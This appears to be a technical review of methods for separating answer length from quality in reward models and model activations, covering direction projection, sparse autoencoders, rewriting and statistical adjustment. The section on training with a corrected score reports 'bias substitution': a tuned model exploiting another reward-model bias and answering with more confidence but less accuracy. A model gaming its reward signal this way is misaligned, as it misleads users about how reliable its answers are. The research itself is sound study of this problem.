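Because the projection happens just before the score, it has a simple interpretation. Where the reward head is a single linear layer with weights $w$,

$$w^\top\big(h - (p^\top h)\,p\big) = \big(w - (w^\top p)\,p\big)^\top h.$$

Removing the direction from every activation therefore has the same effect as editing the head's weights once. The model still computes everything it did before, including any information about length, but the head's output no longer depends on the activation's component along $p$.

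Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. One, DeBERTa, is an older model from OpenAssistant. The other four were near the top of a public leaderboard: one from the Allen Institute for AI, built on Llama-3.1-8B, and three from the Skywork series, built on Llama and Qwen models.

| Accuracy (%), before → after removal | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
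| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6% when the length direction was removed because it had been relying on length. The correct verbose solution was more than twice as long as the incorrect one, so preferring the longer solution gave the right result. On concise solutions, where the correct and incorrect versions had similar lengths, DeBERTa was right 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Its results therefore show that the projection removes a preference for length, but they cannot show whether a judgement of correctness survives, because DeBERTa could not judge correctness on these problems to begin with.

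The newer models had the opposite bias, and their accuracy was 7.5 to 25 points lower when the correct solution was verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B recognised 81.2% of the concise correct solutions but only 56.2% of the verbose ones. Removing the length direction restored most of the lost accuracy in three of the four models. The 2.1-point gain in Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. Accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than one point in all four models. On these problems, removing the direction therefore reduced the penalty for verbosity without making the models worse at judging correctness. This is the strongest result for the view that length is separable from quality.

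A second experiment tested whether a single direction was enough, using iterative null-space projection. This method trains a linear classifier to separate two classes, projects out its direction, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats. If one direction carries the whole difference, the second classifier should do no better than chance, an AUC of 0.5. Before any removal, the AUC for verbose against concise solutions was 0.837 for DeBERTa and at least 0.996 for the others. After one removal it was:

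- 0.509 for AllenAI-Llama-8B
- 0.587 for Skywork-Llama-8B
- 0.608 for DeBERTa
- 0.655 for Skywork-Qwen-8B
- 0.770 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B

Removing one direction was nearly enough to remove length in AllenAI-Llama-8B but clearly not enough in the smallest Skywork model. These classifiers are logistic regressions, so the direction removed may not be the difference of means that Fein and colleagues remove to correct the scores. The theorem from EleutherAI implies that after projecting out the difference of means, no linear classifier could detect length on the examples used to compute it, however the model represents length. Neither test shows whether the removed direction also carried information about quality.

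### What else the direction carries

To look for damage elsewhere, Fein and colleagues ran the corrected models on RewardBench2, a test set covering chat, safety and reasoning. Mean accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and a non-inferiority test ruled out a loss of 5 percentage points or more.

That margin is wide. Fein and colleagues chose it because about 5 points separated the top five models on the leaderboard, so a correction could move a model from first place to fifth and still pass. The average also combines results that varied by model. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models' scores did not fall, and DeBERTa's, at 26.4%, had little room to fall. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had improved most on verbose maths solutions, fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers also narrowed, from 2.81 to 2.49. Fein and colleagues think such narrowing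 shows that spurious signals were removed, but it could equally mean that the model separates good answers from bad ones less sharply.

The correlations between score and length on RewardBench2 are harder to interpret. The method is meant to remove length bias, and for DeBERTa the correlation fell from 0.611 to 0.067. But it rose from 0.369 to 0.441 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, and it rose slightly for the Skywork models.

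Fein and colleagues reply that their method should do this. The newer models penalise verbosity, so removing the penalty raises the scores of long answers and strengthens the correlation between score and length. They never aimed for a correlation of zero, which may well be wrong for answers of mixed quality. The reply is consistent with their goal, but it doesn't explain why the newer models' scores already rose with length on RewardBench2 before the correction (0.27 to 0.47), even though the same models penalised verbose maths solutions. This may be partly because the figures pool different prompts, or the direction may track something narrower than length.

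The rewriting prompt asks the model to make the solution two to three times longer, but also to "add more explanation, detail each step thoroughly, and include additional context". All of these changes go into the difference of means, along with any others the rewriting model tends to make. The direction may therefore encode elaboration, which is padding to someone who only wants the answer but useful to a student who is stuck. Accuracy on GSM8K does not measure whether the elaboration is useful, because it depends only on whether the solution is correct.

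Projecting out a direction can remove useful behaviour along with a bias. In Fein and colleagues' experiments on agreement with users, it removed mostly useful agreement and little flattery. They computed the direction from answers that accept a user's suggested answer and answers that reject it. On one set of questions, when AllenAI-Llama-8B would otherwise have chosen correctly, it preferred a user's wrong suggestion 55.4% of the time before the projection and 52.4% after. When it would otherwise have been wrong, it accepted a user's correct suggestion 78.0% of the time before and 19.6% after.

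They could see this because they measured helpful and harmful agreement separately. The equivalent test for length would measure whether a corrected reward model still rewards detail that a reader needs. In the maths experiment, the corrected model stops penalising added detail, and its overall accuracy on RewardBench2 holds up fairly well, but neither result isolates useful detail. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing, where nobody can simply check the answer.

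### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Developers use reward models to choose among answers to the same prompt, so a test of selection is closer to practice than a correlation over a benchmark. In best-of-64 selection, a model writes 64 answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answer everyday requests from AlpacaEval and problems from GSM8K. For each prompt, they calculated the correlation between score and length across the 64 answers, then averaged the correlations over prompts.

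They compared their projection with post-hoc calibration, a method from Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) that corrects scores without using the model's internals. It fits a smooth curve of score against length over a pool of answers, then subtracts from each score the curve's value at that answer's length.

On AlpacaEval, calibration cut the mean size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but there was no similar reduction within prompts. The table shows the within-prompt correlations and the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the corrected model's picks to the original model's, after a statistical adjustment for length. A win rate of 50% means the correction made no difference.

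| AlpacaEval | Correlation, original | Correlation, projection | Correlation, calibration | Win rate, projection | Win rate, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.42% | 50.43% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.23% | 48.65% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.48% | 50.07% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.69% | 48.24% |
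| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.76% | 51.19% |

After calibration, all four newer models favoured shorter answers within prompts, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. The cause is pooling across prompts, which also allowed the quality head in *ODIN* to keep a preference for longer answers. A curve fitted across prompts mixes the effect of length with differences between prompts, and subtracting it corrects for both. On GSM8K, all five correlations with length were still positive after calibration, and those for the four newer models had increased. This would happen if harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, since the curve would then slope downward and subtracting it would favour longer solutions. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy at picking a correct solution fell from 71.5% to 67.9% after calibration.

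The projection did better on this test, bringing every AlpacaEval correlation closer to zero and improving the picks of four models. However, Fein and colleagues computed a new direction for AlpacaEval instead of reusing the one from the maths solutions. They contrasted the two longest and the two shortest of the 64 answers to each of 293 other prompts. They explain that the choice of data for the direction matters for open-ended requests. But this contrast no longer holds correctness fixed, so the direction also includes any other differences between the longest and shortest answers, such as completeness.

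That could explain the result for AllenAI-Llama-8B. After the correction, its within-prompt correlation moved almost to zero, but its picks won only 46.23% of comparisons with its original picks, significantly less than half. If the removed direction had contained only an unwanted penalty on length, the picks should not have become worse. Fein and colleagues say that the effect of the correction depends on the reward model and on the data used to find the direction, which does not identify what this model lost.

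On GSM8K, where correctness can be checked, the projection raised the average accuracy of the picks from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of this gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by −0.2, +0.2, 0 and −0.1 points. Their scores barely correlated with length within prompts before the projection (0.03 or less in absolute value), so there was almost nothing to remove. For modern reward models, this is evidence that the projection does little harm to judgements of correctness, but not that it improves them.

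*Reward Bias Substitution*, also co-written by Fein and Max Lamparth, discusses the same two corrections. It lists both among the published methods that made the outcome worse in at least one setting, but notes that the projection improved four of the five reward models. The shared authorship makes this a candid reassessment rather than an independent replication.

### Using a corrected score for training

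Training a model on a score puts more pressure on the score than using it to choose among 64 answers, because the model can learn to write whatever the score rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using scores from Skywork-Llama-8B and GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward was the score minus $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens, with four runs for each value of $\lambda$.

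| Penalty $\lambda$ | 0 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length of answers, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average confidence the model states in its trivia answers | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Answers became shorter, as intended, and a developer who checked only MMLU would have seen no harm. But the model answered fewer trivia questions correctly and expressed more confidence in its answers. The paper calls this bias substitution, meaning that once longer answers no longer raise the reward, training exploits another of the reward model's biases. This may happen partly because hedging adds words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a length penalty also discourages expressions of doubt.

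The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 for the strongest penalty. The experiment is also a harsher test than removing a length preference, because Skywork-Llama-8B already penalised verbose solutions somewhat in the maths experiment and here the researchers subtracted a further fixed amount for every token. The loss may therefore come from penalising length too much, and projecting out a direction might not cause it.

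The paper also proves that a benchmark cannot settle in advance whether a correction will help. A simplified version of the proof uses a score $S = L + C + Q$, the sum of length, expressed confidence and real quality, each normally distributed with variance 1. In the benchmark's answers the three are uncorrelated, so taking $L$ out leaves $C + Q$ and appears to work perfectly. Tuning a model on a score, with price $\beta$ for drifting from its starting point, shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with that score, divided by $\beta$. Let $\rho_{LQ}$ be the correlation between length and quality in the answers the model writes before tuning. Then

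$$\text{shift in } Q \text{ with } S = \frac{1 + \rho_{LQ}}{\beta}, \qquad \text{shift in } Q \text{ with } C + Q = \frac{1}{\beta},$$

if confidence and quality are uncorrelated. Removing length from the score therefore changes the quality of the tuned model's answers by $-\rho_{LQ}/\beta$.

The correction lowers the quality of this model's answers if its longer answers tend to be better, with $\rho_{LQ} = 0.5$, because rewarding length had indirectly rewarded content, and raises it if they tend to be worse. The benchmark results are the same in both cases because they depend only on the benchmark's own answers. Whether removing length is harmless therefore depends partly on the model that the score will train.

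The paper recommends testing a corrected reward model by using it to tune, or select outputs from, at least two different generating models, and measuring confidence and agreement with users as well as length. It surveyed 30 published works on reducing reward bias, and none reported everything needed to show that a correction had succeeded without shifting the bias elsewhere.

### Removing features instead of a direction

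A single direction may combine several properties, such as length, explanation and tone. A sparse autoencoder might separate them into features that a researcher can remove individually. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SteerRM* for reward models that prefer Markdown formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold text.

They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and made a plain-text copy of each by deleting only the formatting marks. They ran both versions through a reward model and looked for features that were consistently much more active on the Markdown version. Whenever the reward model scored an answer, they set the top ten features to zero and rebuilt the activations from the rest. Most of the top candidates were in layers 1 to 3, which fits the idea that formatting is a surface property.

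Across six reward models, accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose by 7.3 points on average, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. Sun and colleagues also report that suppressing the difference in activations without splitting it into features did serious damage. Fein and colleagues, by contrast, found small losses on RewardBench2, but the two studies removed different properties.

The main experiments test formatting, and Sun and colleagues mention verbosity as a possible extension. In the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the wrong answer has the more attractive style, which can mean that it is longer as well as better formatted. Some of the 7.3 points could therefore reflect a weaker preference for length. But the ten features are unlikely to be length features, because they came from pairs of answers with the same words. An average over the hard pairs can't show whether the preference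 for length changed.

Their method also changes the reward before it removes anything. Passing the activations through the autoencoder and back changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average in the ten layers they used, and by much less predictable amounts in later layers, so they searched only the early layers. Fein and colleagues found their length direction in the final layer, where these autoencoders rebuild the activations poorly.

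The data is the bigger obstacle to using the method for length. Deleting Markdown leaves every word in place, so the two versions differ only in formatting, and a manual check of 50 pairs found no change in meaning. Shortening an answer means deleting or replacing words, some of which a reader may have needed. Sparse features could make it possible to remove length more precisely, but they would still come from pairs in which someone had to decide which words were padding.

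## Whether a quality direction survives when length is matched

Researchers can compute a quality direction from a matched-length set, in which the better and worse answers are equally long, instead of removing length from the direction afterwards. Any difference between the two groups' activations must then come from something other than length.

They can also test an existing direction on matched answers, but this shows less. In the two-axis model, correlated data gave the tilted quality direction $(0.6, 1)$. When answers have exactly the same length, their projections onto this direction differ only because of quality, so it ranks them perfectly. The direction passes the test, but steering along it still adds length. A direction that passes therefore carries some information about quality but may also include length.

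Researchers can remove the correlation between length and quality in their data by pairing natural answers of equal length, balancing long and short answers within each quality class, or rewriting answers to change only their length. They can also leave the data unchanged and adjust for length statistically.

### Pairing answers of equal length

The simplest method is to keep only pairs whose better and worse answers have the same number of tokens. Its main drawback is that it discards a lot of data, because most natural pairs differ in length.

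Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, looked for a direction in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, that separates reasoning prompts from factual questions. The study concerns prompt length, and neither class is better than the other, but length matching works the same way. The first dataset contrasted competition maths problems with short factual questions. Prompt length alone separated them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.994. Pairing prompts of nearly equal length left only 20 examples, too few to test a probe on activations with 1,024 entries.

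Nabi then pooled four datasets, which gave 97,477 distinct prompts, and matched the two classes' length distributions using bins 10 tokens wide. This produced 400 examples, but length alone still separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.66. The bins may have been too wide. Two prompts in the same bin can differ by up to nine tokens, so length still helps to tell the classes apart if the factual questions tend to be shorter than the maths problems within each bin.

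The two classes of prompts still differed in wording as well as length. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.99, nearly matching the difference-of-means direction's 1.00. The direction's score is therefore weak evidence that it encodes reasoning. Helpful and unhelpful answers matched for length could likewise still differ in tone, formatting or topic.

Nabi also compared the model with a version that another developer had tuned on maths problems with GRPO. Directions computed separately in the two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.45, although each still separated the classes perfectly. Even a well-matched direction may therefore need recomputing after a model is tuned.

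Matching the length of answers to different prompts can introduce a new confound. Suppose 100 words are enough to answer a simple question but not a hard one. Among 100-word answers, the good ones will mostly be to simple questions and the bad ones to hard questions. A quality direction computed from these answers would partly encode how simple the question is. Comparing good and bad answers to the same prompt avoids this problem.

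But even these pairs change what "better" means. As before, let an answer's length be its useful content plus its padding, $L = C + P$. If two answers are equally long and the better one has $k$ more useful words, it must have $k$ fewer words of padding. If content and padding move the activation along directions $u_C$ and $u_P$, the difference between the two answers is

$$k\,(u_C - u_P).$$

The length-matched direction therefore encodes density, the share of an answer's words that are useful. Steering along it might make answers more concise without adding cases they left out. If length is part of what makes an answer good, matching on length removes one of the main ways one answer can be better than another.

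### Balancing long and short answers

Balancing uses more of the data. Suppose a researcher has 200 answers:

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 80 | 20 |
| Short | 20 | 80 |

Let $L$ be 1 for long answers and −1 for short ones, let $Q$ be 1 for good answers and −1 for bad ones, and let the activation be $(L, Q)$. The average $L$ of the good answers is $(80 - 20)/100 = 0.6$, so their mean activation is $(0.6, 1)$, and the mean for the bad answers is $(-0.6, -1)$. The difference of means is $(1.2, 2)$, which is 31 degrees from the quality axis. The tilt is the same as in the two-axis model because length and quality again correlate at 0.6.

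Now average each of the four cells separately and give the cells equal weight:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1,1) + (-1,1)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1,-1) + (-1,-1)\big] = (0,\,2).$$

The weighting removes the tilt but makes the estimate noisier, since the 20 short good answers now count as much in total as the 80 long ones. If all the answers vary equally, the weighted average for the good class is only as precise as an ordinary average of 64 answers. Discarding answers until every cell had 20 would be more wasteful, leaving 80 of the 200.

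With four cells, the researcher can also compute one quality direction from the long answers and another from the short ones, then compare them. If the two are roughly the same, the model represents quality in a similar way at both lengths. If they aren't, equal weighting averages two different directions, and the result may not work well for either long or short answers.

Balancing long and short answers across the quality classes fails to match length if good and bad answers within the same length group differ in average length. Suppose short answers average 100 words in both classes, but long good answers average 500 words and long bad ones 400. With the long and short groups weighted equally, good answers average 300 words and bad ones 250, so the quality direction still tilts partly toward length.

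Natural data may also lack answers for some cells, and then the researcher has to create them. Alam (2026) did this in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, a study of social bias in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some methods score each attention head by how active it is when a model gives unfair answers compared with fair ones, then switch off the highest-scoring heads. Alam asked what such scores measure.

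The prompts asked which of two social groups had more of some trait. An answer counted as unfair if it picked a group and as fair if it declined or hedged. Declining takes more words than picking a group, so unfair answers were mostly short. Alam scored the heads again by contrasting long answers with short ones, ignoring fairness. The new scores correlated with the original ones at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, so the heads appeared to be tracking length.

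To test this, Alam needed long unfair answers and short fair ones. Adding prompts that asked for a detailed explanation or a single short sentence produced both. The experiment used the same 60 questions under four prompts and measured ten heads chosen earlier. Over all 220 answers that could be labelled, the heads' score correlated with length at −0.758. Within each prompt, the picture was different:

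| Prompt | Correlation of score with "unfair" | Correlation of score with length | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0.725 | −0.025 | 60 |
| Verbose | 0.387 | −0.277 | 60 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.615 | 0.224 | 40 |
| Direct answer | 0.780 | −0.679 | 60 |

The pooled correlation came largely from differences between the prompts. The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation in scores. Scores were relatively high for terse answers (about 10 tokens) and step-by-step answers (about 384 tokens) but low for verbose answers (about 165 tokens), so they did not simply rise or fall with length.

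Alam had predicted that the heads would track length, but rejected that hypothesis after these results and regards the terse prompt as decisive. That prompt shows that something other than length moves the score, because the score still followed the fairness label when length hardly changed. It is weaker evidence that length has no effect, because the lengths of the terse answers had a standard deviation of only 5.6 tokens. Even a score that changes with length over hundreds of tokens might barely correlate with it over that range. Under the direct-answer prompt, the correlation with length remained strong. The experiment therefore rules out length as the main explanation of the scores, but length may still influence them.

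Ruling out length did not show that the heads encode fairness. Of the 60 terse answers, 59 were unfair if they named a group and fair if they didn't, so the heads could be responding to the group's name.

These scores are for attention heads and concern bias, but projections onto a helpfulness direction could produce the same misleading pattern. Researchers should therefore compare those projections within prompts too.

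### Rewriting an answer twice

A researcher can use each answer as its own control by asking a language model to lengthen or shorten it and "change nothing else", then comparing the two versions. But the rewriting model usually changes something else too, such as spelling, tone or formatting.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed a correction, which is to rewrite the rewrite. They wanted to measure the average treatment effect of an attribute on a reward model's score, meaning how much the score would change on average if only that attribute changed. Let $R$ be the score and $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ a rewrite of answer $y$, where $w$ is 1 for a long version and 0 for a short one. For an answer that starts out long, the estimates with one and two rewrites are

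$$\text{single: } R(y) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)), \qquad \text{double: } R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)).$$

The double version shortens the answer, lengthens it again, and compares the two rewrites. If the answer starts out short, it lengthens first and then shortens. Because both texts being compared are rewrites, any change that the rewriting model makes every time affects them equally.

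Reber and colleagues tested this on whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should have no effect on its score. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote its opening to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening back, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is $-7.6 - (-5.6) = -2.0$, which wrongly attributes the effect of the typos to the vowel. The double-rewrite estimate is zero. As they added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of the two groups moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

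Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the attribute.

The first assumption is doubtful for length, because shortening tends to delete facts and lengthening tends to add explanation. Suppose a 200-word answer has 150 useful words. A model shortens it to 100 words, 90 of them useful, then expands the short version to 200 words, 100 of them useful. If a judge counts only useful words, the true effect of length is zero. The single-rewrite estimate is $150 - 90 = 60$, and the double-rewrite estimate is $100 - 90 = 10$. The second rewrite removes most of the error because both versions in the comparison have lost the same facts. The remaining error comes from the content that the model added when lengthening.

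Reber and colleagues tested their method on length, using a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model. They sorted film reviews into four cells, long or short and positive or negative, and varied how strongly length went with positive sentiment while keeping the total at 9,374 reviews. The plain comparison's estimate depended heavily on that correlation. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, as they should have, but the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative as the correlation grew, while the double-rewrite estimate held steady. However, losing a fact when a review is shortened doesn't affect its sentiment score as long as the tone remains, so this is an easier test than measuring the effect of length on judged helpfulness.

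They then applied the method to leading reward models of 2024. The estimated effect of length was much smaller with double rewriting than with the plain comparison, and they suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of plain comparisons. That can't be true of every reward model, since one trained on the HelpSteer3 data often scored a verbose wrong answer above a concise correct one. But the result is still a good reason not to infer a preference for length from a correlation between length and score.

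The method measures effects on a score $R$, but it can also be applied to directions. Replacing $R$ with the projection $d^\top h$ gives the average change in the projection when length changes. Replacing $R$ with the whole activation gives a difference of means, which is a length direction in which the rewriting model's constant effects cancel out. Fein and colleagues computed a length direction from verbose rewrites, but it lacks this correction because it contrasts original solutions with single rewrites.

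Rewriting a response to change its quality while keeping its length fixed is harder. Reber and colleagues point out that the wording of the instruction determines which attribute changes. One of their examples asks for a more helpful response that provides "additional relevant information or clarification". This is clearer than a request for helpfulness alone, but adding information takes more words. If the instruction also fixes the length, the model has to cut something to make room, and the original and the rewrite again differ in density.

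### Adjusting for length statistically

A researcher can also keep the answers as they are and subtract the part of each score that length predicts. In the rank-based version, the researcher replaces each answer's score and length with their ranks, fits a line that predicts score rank from length rank, and keeps the residual, the part the line doesn't predict. Using ranks allows for curved relationships between score and length, as long as they only rise or only fall.

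Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, applied this to possible signals of whether a model's answer to a maths or science problem is correct. Length alone was a strong signal, as ranking answers to 500 competition maths problems from shortest to longest gave an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 across eight models. This was presumably because harder problems led to longer answers and more errors. As a check on the method, adjusting length for itself gave an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is chance.

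Counting hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B, but this fell to 0.474 after adjusting for length. Althoubi concludes that the count was measuring length. That may be too strong, because if a hard problem makes a model both hedge and write more, adjusting for length also removes some real evidence of doubt. The result also depends on the type of adjustment. When Althoubi instead divided the number of hedging words by the length of the answer, the AUROC fell only to 0.611.

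The AUROC of one probe, which read the activation at the last token, rose instead, from 0.466 to 0.510 after adjustment for length. Althoubi interprets this to mean that the probe's correlation with length had been suppressing a signal. The rise does show that controlling for length can raise a score as well as lower it. But both values are close to chance, and the adjusted one is closer. The probe went from ranking answers slightly backwards to hardly ranking them at all, so the rise is not evidence of a hidden direction for correctness.

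Adjusting for length can also introduce length into a signal that was barely related to it. For Gemma-3-12B, the AUROC of the hedging count fell from 0.467 to 0.148, so after adjustment, answers with more hedging for their length were much more likely to be correct. This may be because the model rarely hedges. If most answers contain no hedging words, they all have the same rank, and subtracting a multiple of length leaves only length with its sign reversed. Ranking this model's maths answers from shortest to longest gave an AUROC of 0.893. Reversing that order would give 0.107, not far from 0.148.

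Adjusting for length would also make a perfect measure of quality less accurate. In the two-axis model, a probe that measures $Q$ exactly has an AUROC of 1 for telling above-average answers from below-average ones. Adjusting it for length gives $Q - 0.6L$ again, and the AUROC falls to 0.88 if $L$ and $Q$ are jointly normal.

Length-controlled AUROC avoids this penalty by comparing good answers only with bad answers of similar length, whereas ordinary AUROC compares every good answer with every bad one. The simplest way to calculate it is to sort the answers into length bins, compute the AUROC within each bin, and average the results, weighting each bin by its number of good–bad pairs.

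Suppose each of the 200 answers is scored by its length. A random good answer is long and a random bad one short with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. They have the same length with probability 0.32, and ties count as half. The ordinary AUROC is therefore $0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80$, which could be mistaken for the result of a decent quality probe. Within the long bin and within the short bin, every comparison is a tie, so the length-controlled AUROC is 0.5. A score that matches quality exactly gets 1 on both measures.

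Answers in a wide bin can still differ enough in length to affect the result, while a narrow bin contains few comparisons. Nabi faced the same trade-off. A bin with only good or only bad answers contributes nothing, so the result applies only to lengths at which both occur.

*Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) uses length-controlled AUROC to evaluate measures that detect false statements from a model's attention patterns. Controlling for length lowered the scores by up to 0.28. The measures that carried most of the signal still reached 0.62 to 0.84, so length explained only part of their apparent success.

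### Quality directions at equal length

One recent attempt to steer along a quality direction did not control for length in this way. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tried to get Llama and Gemma models to write better training examples in 11 languages, including Amharic and Maltese. For each language, they contrasted human-written sentences with copies that a translation model had translated into English, then Chinese, then English again, and finally back into the original language. Quality here means that the text sounds human-written, not that it is helpful.

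Their procedure does not match the two sets for length. Each copy should say roughly what the original says, which keeps the lengths close, but repeated translation can drop words. They averaged activations over all the tokens in each set, but this does not necessarily make length irrelevant.

It doesn't necessarily. In many language models, including Llama models, the first position of a text has an activation $s$ far larger than the others. If the average includes it, texts with a mean length of $N$ tokens contribute $s/N$, and the difference between human-written and translated text contains

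$$\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{human}}} - \frac{1}{N_{\text{translated}}}\right) s.$$

Even a small difference in length could then have a large effect on the quality direction. One of Cegin and colleagues' results fits this. They also computed a direction for each language by contrasting it with the others. In the Llama models, the quality and language directions were almost parallel for Amharic, Hebrew and Maltese and almost exactly opposite for the other languages. Opposite directions lie along the same line, so something common to both contrasts probably dominates them, although Cegin and colleagues take the opposite directions as a sign that quality is not tied to a particular language. The common factor could be $s$, if sentences in those three languages take more tokens than average and human-written sentences are slightly longer than their translated copies. Comparing the token counts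 would be an easy check.

Reward models provide better evidence at matched length. The weights of a reward model's final layer are a direction learned from preference data. In Fein and colleagues' maths experiment, the four newer reward models usually scored the correct solution higher even when it was concise, which made it about as long as the incorrect one. The incorrect solutions were slightly longer, so a bias against length could have helped these models, but not by much, because removing the length direction hardly changed their accuracy.

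So a direction that distinguishes correct from incorrect answers can survive when length is nearly matched, at least in a reward model and for school maths. But developers train the whole reward model to make such distinctions, so a model that generates text may not have the same direction.

Helpfulness in open-ended answers is a harder case. When Hu and colleagues matched answers for length, people still preferred the detailed ones slightly more often than not, which suggests that a direction could encode something besides length. But that experiment did not look at activations. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data by length, their reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance, though perhaps partly because it had fewer pairs to learn from. Nabi, Alam, Althoubi, and Cegin and colleagues studied other properties and did not test a helpfulness direction on pairs of equally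 long answers, so their work leaves open whether such a direction survives in a generating model.

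## What steering and ablation can show when they also change length

A quality direction can change how much a model writes even if the answers used to compute it all had the same length. For example, steering a model to be more thorough will usually lengthen its answers, and a judge biased toward long answers will then rate them higher whether or not the extra words help. In the two-axis model, a judge that weights length and quality equally would score a step along the tilted direction $(0.6, 1)$ as an improvement of 1.6 units, more than a third of which comes from length.

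If ablating a direction shortens a model's answers, their scores may also fall. The direction will then look necessary for quality, although it may only have kept the model writing.

### Total, direct and mediated effects

Let $A$ be 1 if the researcher steers or ablates and 0 otherwise. Write $M_a$ for the length of the answer that results from $A = a$, and $Y_{a,m}$ for the score an answer would get under $A = a$ if its length were $m$. Causal inference distinguishes four effects:

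$$\text{total} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{1,M_1} - Y_{0,M_0}], \qquad \text{controlled direct}(m) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{1,m} - Y_{0,m}],$$

$$\text{natural direct} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{1,M_0} - Y_{0,M_0}], \qquad \text{mediated} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{0,M_1} - Y_{0,M_0}].$$

Judea Pearl formalised these definitions, which *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) lists together. The mediated effect is also known as the natural indirect effect.

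Suppose unsteered answers average 100 words and score 6.0, while steered answers average 150 words and score 6.8, so the total effect of steering is 0.8. If the unsteered answers would have scored 6.5 at 150 words, the effect mediated by length is 0.5. If the steered answers would have scored 6.3 at 100 words, the natural direct effect is 0.3.

The two parts add up to the total here, but they don't always. Steering might add useful points that fit only in the longer answer, and then neither the steering nor the extra length would improve the answer much alone.

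The controlled direct effect compares steered and unsteered answers at a length the researcher chooses, such as 120 words. It is the easiest direct effect to measure, but as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes, it cannot capture the indirect effect.

In the example, a researcher can observe only the scores of 6.0 and 6.8. The other two scores belong to answers that nobody wrote, so the researcher has to construct them, for instance by padding or cutting real answers, or estimate their scores by regression.

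### How adjusting for length can mislead

The usual regression predicts the score from the intervention and the length, and treats the coefficient on the intervention as its direct effect. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) sets out the assumptions this requires. Running the same prompts with and without steering satisfies the assumptions about the intervention itself. But the regression also assumes that nothing else affects both length and score, and useful content affects both.

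Suppose a judge gives one point for every 50 useful words and ignores padding. Unsteered answers contain $C$ useful words and no padding, and steering adds 50 words of padding to each. Steering has no effect on the score, either directly or through length. But an unsteered answer of length $L$ scores $L/50$, and a steered one scores $(L - 50)/50$, so the regression finds

$$Y = \frac{L}{50} - A.$$

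The regression fits the data perfectly, but it wrongly estimates that 50 extra words raise the score by a point and that steering lowers it by a point. These estimates are wrong because the regression compares steered and unsteered answers of equal length, and the steered answer then has 50 fewer useful words.

Comparing steered and unsteered answers to the same prompt removes differences in content between prompts. But if steering always adds 50 words, the longer answer to each prompt is always the steered one, and no regression can separate the effect of steering from the effect of length. To separate them, some steered answers have to be as short as unsteered ones, a condition statisticians call positivity.

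Adjusting for length, even correctly, may hide a real improvement. If steering makes a model add a caveat that the reader needs, the answer gets longer, and the adjustment may remove the caveat's value from the estimate along with the effect of length. A direction can therefore be useful even if its direct effect, the part that remains after the adjustment, is zero.

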